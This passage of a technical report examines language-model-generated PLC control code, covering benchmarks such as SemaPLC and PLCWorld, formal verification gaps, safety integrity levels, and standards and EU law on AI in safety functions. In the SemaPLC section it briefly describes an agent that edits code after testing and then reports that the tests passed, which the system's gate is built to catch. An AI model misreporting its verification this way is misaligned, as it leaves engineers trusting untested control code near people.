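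CycleGen raised the share of programs that behaved correctly from 74.63% to 83.31%, averaged over the eight models. Most of the gain came from having more versions to choose from. Generating five versions and taking the first that passed a compiler check reached 79.94%. With repair included, choosing by test results instead of taking the first usable version added 1.62 percentage points. CycleGen used more than nine times as many tokens as writing one program, and going from five versions to eight brought no further improvement.

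The tests added so little partly because many were wrong. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* reports a pilot on 24 tasks in which the correct reference program passed every scored test in only 75 of the 138 test sets that ran reliably. CycleGen can still use these tests because it ranks the versions and doesn't require any of them to pass everything. But if the model gets a requirement wrong, the tests may favor a version with the same error. The researchers also developed CycleGen on the benchmark they used to score it, so its gain on new tasks may be smaller.

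### Keeping the checks tied to the program

An agent that repairs its own code can break step 4 of the argument. It might test a program, make one more small change and then report that the tests passed. The SemaPLC system, described in *SemaPLC*, guards against this with a gate that the agent has to pass before the task counts as complete. The gate requires three kinds of check:

- Specification: the agent reviews the program against the requirements, using a checklist that covers points such as undriven outputs and conflicting commands.
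- Compilation: the compiler builds the program together with the rest of the project.
- Live runtime: a test copy runs while the system forces its inputs and reads its outputs.

The system counts a reported pass only if the log of what the tools did contains a matching record. Any edit to the program cancels all earlier results. The agent can attempt two repairs per check. If the program still hasn't passed, the system reports the task as incomplete and lists the unresolved checks.

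In a task based on a coking refinery, the runtime check caught an error in an early draft that had compiled. The controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2500 when the flow transmitter failed, with the fault taking priority. The draft used one fixed value for both cases, so when the system forced a low flow, the setpoint was 2500 instead of 500. The agent corrected the value, and all the checks ran again.

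The researchers first tested SemaPLC on 117 separate function blocks from the Agents4PLC benchmark. Before the test, they revised 53 of the tasks because PLC engineers had found wrong constants, contradictions and properties that were always true. Specialists had prepared these properties for research, so properties that a language model writes for an ordinary project are unlikely to be much better.

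Averaged over seven models, SemaPLC passed 72.6% of the repaired tasks, compared with 63.9% for Agents4PLC. A pass required only 80% of a task's properties to hold. In a separate check of 32 programs containing a common type of timer, the formal tool reached no verdict on any of their 174 properties. This gap matters because timing is where a controller depends most on how fast the equipment responds.

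The second test used 65 sections of larger plant projects. Each program had to fit into an existing project and produce the same outputs as a hidden reference. SemaPLC scored 52.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 31.4 for AutoPLC. With GPT-5.5, SemaPLC scored 65.4, only slightly ahead of the best rival at 63.6. In a breakdown for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 24.4% of the checks on SemaPLC's programs found a wrong value. Most of these wrong values came from tests that pushed an input past its limits, when a correct response matters most.

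CycleBench tested the gate independently, though only with a reconstructed version of SemaPLC running on GPT-4o. The gate accepted 75 programs, six of which behaved incorrectly, and rejected 42 correct ones. An engineer could tolerate many false rejections, but the gate can't replace commissioning tests when 8% of the programs it accepts behave incorrectly.

SemaPLC's developers, who include staff at the robot maker KUKA, have built it into KUKA's engineering software, iiQWorks. Citing reports on an unspecified number of internal projects, they say it cut PLC development time by 45% on average, but this figure does not measure safety. They still leave final acceptance to plant-specific tests and commissioning led by engineers.

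### Putting a plant in the loop

CycleBench and SemaPLC both test a program by supplying its inputs. If the test script turns on the sensor for a closed gripper, the program receives that signal even if it never closed the gripper. In a plant, the program's own commands help determine what the sensors read next.

*PLCWorld* connects generated programs to a simulated plant. Each scan goes through three calculations:

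(new memory, outputs) = program(memory, inputs)

new plant state = plant(plant state, outputs, conditions)

new inputs = sensors(new plant state, conditions)

The new inputs feed the next scan, which closes the loop. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each with several sets of conditions, for a total of 473 cases. The conditions include how quickly a device responds and when a request arrives. Half the tasks involve moving equipment into position, and the others involve picking up, moving and handing over workpieces.

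The paper's main example is a program that tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then starts the lift. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close. If the program waits 0.15 seconds, a gripper that needs 0.12 seconds will be holding the workpiece when the lift starts, but one that needs 0.18 seconds will leave it behind. The commands come in the right order both times, so a property such as "never lift before commanding the gripper to close" holds even when the lift fails. A program tested only with a fast gripper would also appear to work.

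Engineers usually repair a fixed wait before the lift by waiting instead for a sensor that detects a held workpiece. They could also write this requirement as a property, "never start the lift unless the holding sensor is on". A model checker would then find the fault in the fixed wait without a model of the gripper.

Other requirements can't be written this way. Suppose two carriages share a rail and must stay 10 centimetres apart, but the controller has sensors only at the ends of the rail. None of its inputs or outputs gives the distance between the carriages. Buzhinsky and Vyatkin (2019), in *Combining closed-loop test generation and execution by means of model checking*, point out that many safety-critical properties refer to the plant and can't be expressed through the controller's inputs and outputs alone. They call checking the controller by itself open-loop model checking, and checking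 it together with a model of the plant closed-loop model checking. *HyPLC* (2019) describes an early approach to PLC verification that covered only the software's properties and ignored the plant's physical behaviour.

Unlike CycleBench, which requires a program to match a reference scan by scan, PLCWorld accepts any sequence of commands that brings the plant to the required state within the rules. This is fairer to a program that solves the task in an unexpected way.

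### Success, violations and the Execution Gap

PLCWorld scores success and safety separately. A case succeeds if the plant reaches its goal by the deadline, with the required steps in the required order. It counts as a violation if the program ever breaks a safety constraint, for example by moving something into a prohibited area, even if the plant recovers and finishes the task. GPT-5.5 wrote three programs for each task, which gave 1,419 cases:

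| Outcome | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no violation observed | 873 | 61.5 |
| Success, with a violation | 16 | 1.1 |
| Failure, no violation observed | 289 | 20.4 |
| Failure, with a violation | 215 | 15.2 |
| Program rejected before it ran | 26 | 1.8 |

The first row covers programs that finished their task safely. Few programs finished unsafely. Many failed without a safety violation, including some that got stuck.

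The Execution Gap measures how much a preliminary check lets through:

Execution Gap = accepted cases with a failure or a violation / all accepted cases

For GPT-5.5, this gap is (16 + 289 + 215) / 1,393, or 37.3%. The check looked only at the program's structure, the types of its inputs and outputs, and whether it used supported commands, so 37.3% is not the failure rate of formally verified programs. A model's gap can also be smaller because the check rejected more of its programs. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a gap of 30.7%, but the check rejected almost 18% of its cases, and its overall success rate was slightly below GPT-5.5's.

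GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of the easy cases, 84.09% of the medium ones and only 24.51% of the hard ones. The next table splits these results by task type.

| Difficulty | Motion: success (%) | Motion: violations (%) | Handling: success (%) | Handling: violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.33 | 1.67 | 97.83 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 75.58 | 7.05 | 93.06 | 1.77 |
| Hard | 15.97 | 65.12 | 27.87 | 32.24 |

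In an easy task, the program controls one function, such as closing a gripper. A medium task links several functions in one job. In a hard task, independent jobs share equipment or space, so the program must decide which job goes first and keep the other out of the way. Hard tasks also have far more signals, with an average of 128 for the motion tasks compared with 9 for the easy ones, so sharing may not be the only cause of the drop. Doubling the final deadline raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, so slowness was not the main problem.

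### What four verification workflows added

The researchers then ran GPT-5.5 inside adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC, with one program per task. They compared each workflow with a single direct run of the same model. The token counts are medians from a separate sample of 18 tasks.

| Method | Success (%) | Difference from direct run (points) | Tokens per task (thousands) |
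|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 61.10 | – | 11.5 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.93 | −3.17 | 48.3 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.85 | −8.25 | 73.1 |
| AutoPLC | 63.00 | +1.90 | 31.0 |
| SemaPLC | 55.39 | −5.71 | 523.9 |

None of the differences is large enough to rule out chance, and no workflow consistently improved both success and safety across the task groups. AutoPLC did better than the direct run on the hard handling tasks, with fewer violations, but completed fewer of the hard motion tasks.

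Passing a workflow's own checks didn't guarantee that a program would work in the plant either. SemaPLC's programs passed its checks for 89 of the 100 tasks, but those programs succeeded in 242 of 414 cases and caused a violation in 81. Agents4PLC, which used a model checker on the code itself, had more surprising results.

| Result of Agents4PLC's own check | Programs | Successful cases | Cases with a violation |
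|---|---|---|---|
| Properties satisfied | 11 | 37 of 40 | 0 |
| A property violated | 14 | 49 of 53 | 0 |
| A property satisfied only vacuously | 6 | 16 of 26 | 0 |
| Check timed out | 69 | 148 of 354 | 85 |

Programs that passed the formal check had a success rate of 92.5% and no violations, but programs that failed it had the same success rate. This is probably because many of the properties they failed were wrong, since GPT-5.5 had written them from the task description. The groups contain different tasks, so the comparison can't measure how much verification contributes. Every violation came from a program that the checker hadn't finished checking. Most of the code was never verified, which was a bigger problem in these tests than failures of verified code.

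The researchers limited formal checking to 120 seconds per attempt. A company could allow much more, but extra minutes may not help much. When the researchers gave 63 of LLM4PLC's timed-out models 300 seconds, 61 timed out again. The tested workflows also differed slightly from the originals. For example, LLM4PLC ran without the engineer included in its original workflow, and the researchers rebuilt Agents4PLC from its published description because the released code was incomplete. The results are therefore fair evidence that adding these checks to a strong model doesn't automatically help, but weaker evidence of what each workflow could do if its developers ran it.

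### When the code and its properties share a mistake

One of the 11 programs that passed Agents4PLC's formal check failed under all three sets of conditions, and it appears to account for all three failures in that group. Its task was to release a workpiece from a gripper onto a receiver. Input X22 turns on when the receiver has the workpiece.

GPT-5.5 mistakenly treated X22 as a signal that the receiver was ready, so the program waited for X22 before opening the gripper. The properties contained the same mistake. One required X22 to be on whenever the program opened the gripper before completing the task. The program satisfied that property, so it passed the model checker.

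In the simulated plant, X22 couldn't turn on until the gripper released the workpiece and it reached the receiver. The program waited through all 1,600 scans with the workpiece still in the gripper.

The model checker missed the problem because it had no model of the plant. It allowed every input to take any value at any time, so X22 could turn on while the gripper was still closed. This makes the proof of a prohibition such as "never both outputs at once" stronger, because the proof covers everything the plant could do and more. But it is misleading when checking for progress, because a program can appear able to finish only because the checker supplies a signal that the plant would never produce.

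The stuck gripper broke no safety constraint, but the opposite mistake could be worse. A program that treated a "ready" signal as proof that the receiver had the workpiece might pull away a support too early and drop the load.

A shared mistake would be less likely if someone other than the model wrote the properties. Better documentation might not have helped here, because the task description already gave the correct meaning of X22. In practice, documents often leave out such details. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a programming assistant for a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The list of inputs and outputs didn't specify where the disc magazines were, which sensor value meant that a magazine was loaded, or in what order the discs passed the sorting arms. The researchers had to explain all of this before the model could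 program the machine.

### Checking the program and the plant together

Closed-loop model checking could catch both the fixed wait and the misread signal. For the gripper, an engineer would model the closing time as an unknown number of scans. With 10-millisecond scans, a closing time of 0.10 to 0.20 seconds takes 10 to 20 scans. The checker would try all 11 possibilities and return a counterexample in which the lift starts before the gripper has closed. For the receiver, X22 would turn on in the model only after a transfer, so a property requiring the task to finish would fail.

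Modelling the plant makes state explosion worse. Five devices, each with 11 possible response times, have 161,051 combinations of response times, even if nothing else varies. PLCWorld tests fewer than five sets of conditions per task on average, so a program can pass every test and still fail with a slightly slower gripper.

Buzhinsky and Vyatkin propose a compromise for systems too large to search completely. A model checker first generates a limited set of test runs that together reach the different values in the controller and plant models and exercise each part of the requirements. A second model checker then tests the full requirements on those runs only. This is much faster than a complete search and still checks the controller together with the plant model, but it can't guarantee that other runs meet the requirements. Engineers must also build the plant model and write the requirements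 in temporal logic.

A plant model can be wrong too. *PLCWorld* does not compare its simulated equipment with measurements from real machines, and it leaves out contact forces and bending. A real gripper might close on time and signal that it is holding an oily part, which then slips out during the lift. The benchmark would not fail a program for this kind of slip.

Kersting and Benndorf conclude that testing whether a program works requires expert review or hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real controller runs against simulated or physical equipment. Their assistant can load a program onto the controller, but only after an engineer confirms. So far they have demonstrated it on one machine and have not measured how often its programs are right. An engineer could test the motor program by holding the forward contactor closed with the power disconnected and pressing reverse. If the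 reverse contactor closes, the engineer needs to add a sensor that reports whether the forward contactor has opened, and probably a mechanical interlock that works whatever the program does.

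## What safety standards allow a language model to do

A mechanical interlock protects the motor whatever the program does. Engineers throughout hazardous industry likewise assume that the ordinary control system will sometimes fail, and they add separate equipment to keep the failure from hurting anyone. Functional safety is the discipline of deciding what that equipment must do and how reliable it has to be. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, dates from the late 1990s and wasn't written with language models in mind, but its logic largely determines where a company can use one.

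### From a hazard to a safety function

A hazard analysis of the overflowing tank would start by identifying how the process could go wrong. In one common method, a team applies a fixed list of guide words to each part of the process. The list published by the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs includes "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". For the flow into the tank, "more" suggests an overflow and "reverse" suggests liquid running back into the supply pipe. The team then estimates how often each event could happen and how badly it could hurt someone.

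If a risk is too large to accept, the team specifies a safety function, such as closing the inlet when the level reaches a set height. A glossary by PR electronics, another equipment maker, lists the usual parts of such a function: a sensor, a logic solver that decides when to act, and a final element that carries out the action, in this case a valve.

The required reliability depends on how often the plant will need the function and how many accidents the company can tolerate, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains:

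acceptable probability of failure = tolerable accidents per year / demands per year

If the control system lets the level rise too high once every two years, and the company will accept an overflow once in 4,000 years, the safety function may fail once in 2,000 demands (0.00025 / 0.5 = 0.0005). IEC 61508 sorts such figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this one falls in SIL 3. The last column of the table gives the number of tests a system would have to pass without failure to show with 95% confidence that its probability of failure is below the upper limit for its level.

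| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Flawless tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

These limits apply to functions that a plant needs at most once a year. For functions that act more often, IEC 61508 limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. SIL 3 allows fewer than one in 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years of continuous operation.

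### Why a few hundred tests are not enough

A developer might propose a language model as the logic solver for the tank and report that it handled 300 test situations without a mistake. A model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing this. The result is therefore evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. At 1%, the tank would overflow once every 200 years instead of the required once every 4,000. Supporting the required failure rate of 0.0005 would take about 6,000 tests without a failure, or about 9,500 with one.

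Published results for language models fall far short of SIL requirements. GPT-5 wrote dangerous plans for nearly one in five of DESPITE's hard household tasks, a rate that would not meet even SIL 1. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were deliberately hard and a planner is not a safety function, but it gives an idea of the size of the gap.

The 6,000 tests would also have to be a fair sample of the situations that will arise at the tank, which a benchmark rarely is. Even then, they wouldn't satisfy the standard, because the probabilities apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, as the software company itemis points out. A mistake in a specification or program is a systematic fault, which causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, and engineers can't meaningfully assess it as a probability. IEC 61508 therefore also sets requirements for how engineers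 specify, design and verify the system, and these get stricter with each level. A team can trace every line of a short shut-off program to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the billions of learned values in a language model. If the supplier updates the model, the earlier test results also no longer describe the system in use.

### Independent protection

The calculation for the tank assumes that the safety function and the control system fail independently. If both read the same level sensor, and 5% of the dangerous rises happen because that sensor sticks, the safety function will miss those rises and the tank will overflow about once every 40 years, even if the rest of the safety function is perfect. Engineers avoid this by giving the safety function its own sensor, logic and valve.

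A language model can undermine the separation between control and safety systems even when they share no hardware. If one model writes both the control program and the shut-off program, it may misread something the same way in both. GPT-5.5 made a similar error when it misread an input signal both in a program and in the properties meant to check it. Separate wiring also doesn't help much if the model has permission to edit the safety controller's program.

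If the shut-off is separate enough to work whatever the control program does, the control program doesn't need to reach SIL 3, and a language model can help write it. The quality of that program still matters. If it doubled the number of dangerous rises to one a year, the overflow rate would also double unless the company made the safety function twice as reliable.

### Plants, robots and road vehicles

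IEC 61511 turns these ideas into a procedure for process plants. The operator assesses the hazards, divides the safety functions among layers of protection, writes a specification for each function and looks for faults that several layers could share. The ordinary control system can count as one layer, but the operator can normally claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk for it. An agent that adjusts set points, as in Vyas and Mercangöz's heater experiment, would belong to that control system, and the plant would still need a separate system that can shut the process down.

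ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot itself and another on the finished installation, including its fences, scanners and tools. The 2025 revision states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly and includes limits for robots that work close to people. A safety function might stop the robot when someone opens a gate, or keep it below a set speed while a person is nearby. A language model can choose the robot's next task as long as these functions work whatever the model chooses.

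Safety standards cover only some of the dangers. A speed limit protects a person from a fast-moving arm, but not from bleach in a coffee cup or a knife left within a child's reach. Factories can reduce such risks by controlling which objects and people enter the robot's workspace. This is much harder in homes, and ISO 10218 doesn't cover household robots.

Road vehicles have separate standards for two kinds of danger. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a braking computer that fails. It grades each hazard from A to D according to how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people could control it. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera that can't pick out a truck against a bright sky. It requires developers to look for dangerous situations, including ones they don't yet know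 about, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO 26262 covers development tools as well as the car's own systems, so it applies to a language model that only writes test scenarios. The development team considers whether the tool could introduce a fault or fail to detect one, and how likely someone is to notice. If other checks would very probably catch the tool's errors, the team can use it without qualifying it separately. This is a practical reason to have people review the generated scenarios, because otherwise the team has to justify its confidence in the model itself.

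ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance rather than requirements, so a manufacturer can't certify a product against it. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment protected by conventional safety functions, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. A language model that vetoes robot plans would belong to the first group if people relied on the veto for protection, and one that writes shut-off code would belong to the third.

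The report also sorts AI technologies into three classes by how well existing methods can establish their safety. Existing standards are enough for the simplest technologies, the second class needs additional measures, and no known set of measures is sufficient for the third. A large language model making safety decisions would probably fall into the third class today, because nobody can specify its behaviour completely.

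### The agencies' guidance on operational technology

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and water works. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), nine government agencies from seven countries write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They reason that models can invent plausible but false information, which could lead operators to run a plant in an unsafe condition.

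CISA and its partners describe a plant's computers in levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They accept some machine learning near the equipment. Small predictive models already run on some controllers at level 1, where their tasks can include keeping equipment in a known safe state. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. This description doesn't prohibit other arrangements, but an agent that sends recovery commands to a reactor would go well beyond common practice.

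For AI that does influence control, the agencies recommend several precautions:

- Limit active control by AI unless a person is involved in the decisions.
- Where AI changes control logic, add points at which a person must intervene, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a second sensor.
- Return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly.
- Send data out of the plant for the AI to analyse, without giving the AI permanent access to the plant's network.
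- Add the ways the AI could fail to the plant's existing safety procedures.

Human involvement is weaker protection than it may appear. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. Operators may also check recommendations less closely after approving a long run of good ones.

The guidance is voluntary and presents expert judgement rather than new experiments. But it fits the test results for language models and the way KUKA and ABB use these models, in software for engineers who test the output before a machine runs it.

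### Machinery law in the European Union

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It doesn't ban machine learning from safety functions, but its strictest category includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess every product in that category, so the manufacturer can't simply declare that a product complies.

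It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a language model whose learned values no longer change. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that it may, if training has prepared the model to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it stands to gain from a broad reading, while manufacturers may prefer a narrower one. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry associations worried that people would interpret the new provisions differently. They wanted independent assessment of AI safety functions to start at least 24 months after the official guide settles the matter. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the delay.

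Some requirements apply to a self-evolving machine even if the learned part performs no safety function. Its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. This last requirement could be a problem for a system like RoboGuard, in which a language model writes new safety rules whenever the robot's map changes. The manufacturer would have to show that a badly written rule can't put anyone in danger.

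Under amendments in force since July 2026, the European Union's AI Act no longer applies its detailed requirements for high-risk systems directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, expects this to spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment under the AI Act (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*).

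For up to 18 months, new machines will have to meet the Machinery Regulation but not the additional AI requirements. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change because AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards or human judgement. Requirements for AI safety components in products still directly under the AI Act, such as lifts, are also delayed until the same date in 2028. Whether the Commission's new requirements are as strict as the ones they replace will matter more than the delay.

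The amendments also define a safety component as any component that is meant to protect people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A language model that plans a robot's work could therefore count as one even if its developer never intended it to perform a safety function. Whether the law then treats it as high-risk depends on further conditions.

### Keep the model out, or admit it with evidence

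One position is that a language model should have no part in any safety function. The case for this is strong wherever a simple device can do the job. For example, a level switch and a valve can keep a tank from overfilling. Engineers know how these devices fail, and a technician can test them every year. Replacing the switch's logic with a language model would add cost, delay and new kinds of failure for little gain, because the only decision is whether the level is too high.

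The case for excluding language models from safety decisions is weaker for dangers that no simple sensor can detect, such as a robot putting a knife near a child. If the model is excluded, the robot may have no protection against that danger unless its manufacturer keeps it away from knives or children. Supporters of admitting the model can argue that partial protection is better than none. A model that catches 90% of dangerous plans would prevent most of the harm, although it would fall just short of SIL 1, which requires catching more than 90%.

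The evidence for using a language model in a safety function would have to include thousands of representative tests on a fixed version, an analysis of the mistakes it shares with the planner, and an argument for why it won't perform worse in untested situations. That argument is the hardest part, and more testing alone can't supply it. Nobody has yet published such a case for a language model in robotics, autonomous driving or industrial control. Manufacturers can avoid most of this work by keeping the model out of safety functions, so for now they also have a commercial reason to be cautious.

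A compromise is to let the model add restrictions but never remove any. Brunke and colleagues' filter could work this way if a conventional system separately enforced the ordinary speed and distance limits. The model might stop the robot from carrying water over a laptop, but it couldn't raise the speed limit. The manufacturer would claim no risk reduction for the model's restrictions, so it wouldn't need to prove that the model reaches an integrity level. If the model missed a danger, the robot would be no less safe than without the model, provided nobody had dropped another precaution because they trusted the model.

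This arrangement makes sense for a kitchen robot that can safely put down what it is holding and wait, but much less for a car in a fast lane, where stopping isn't safe.
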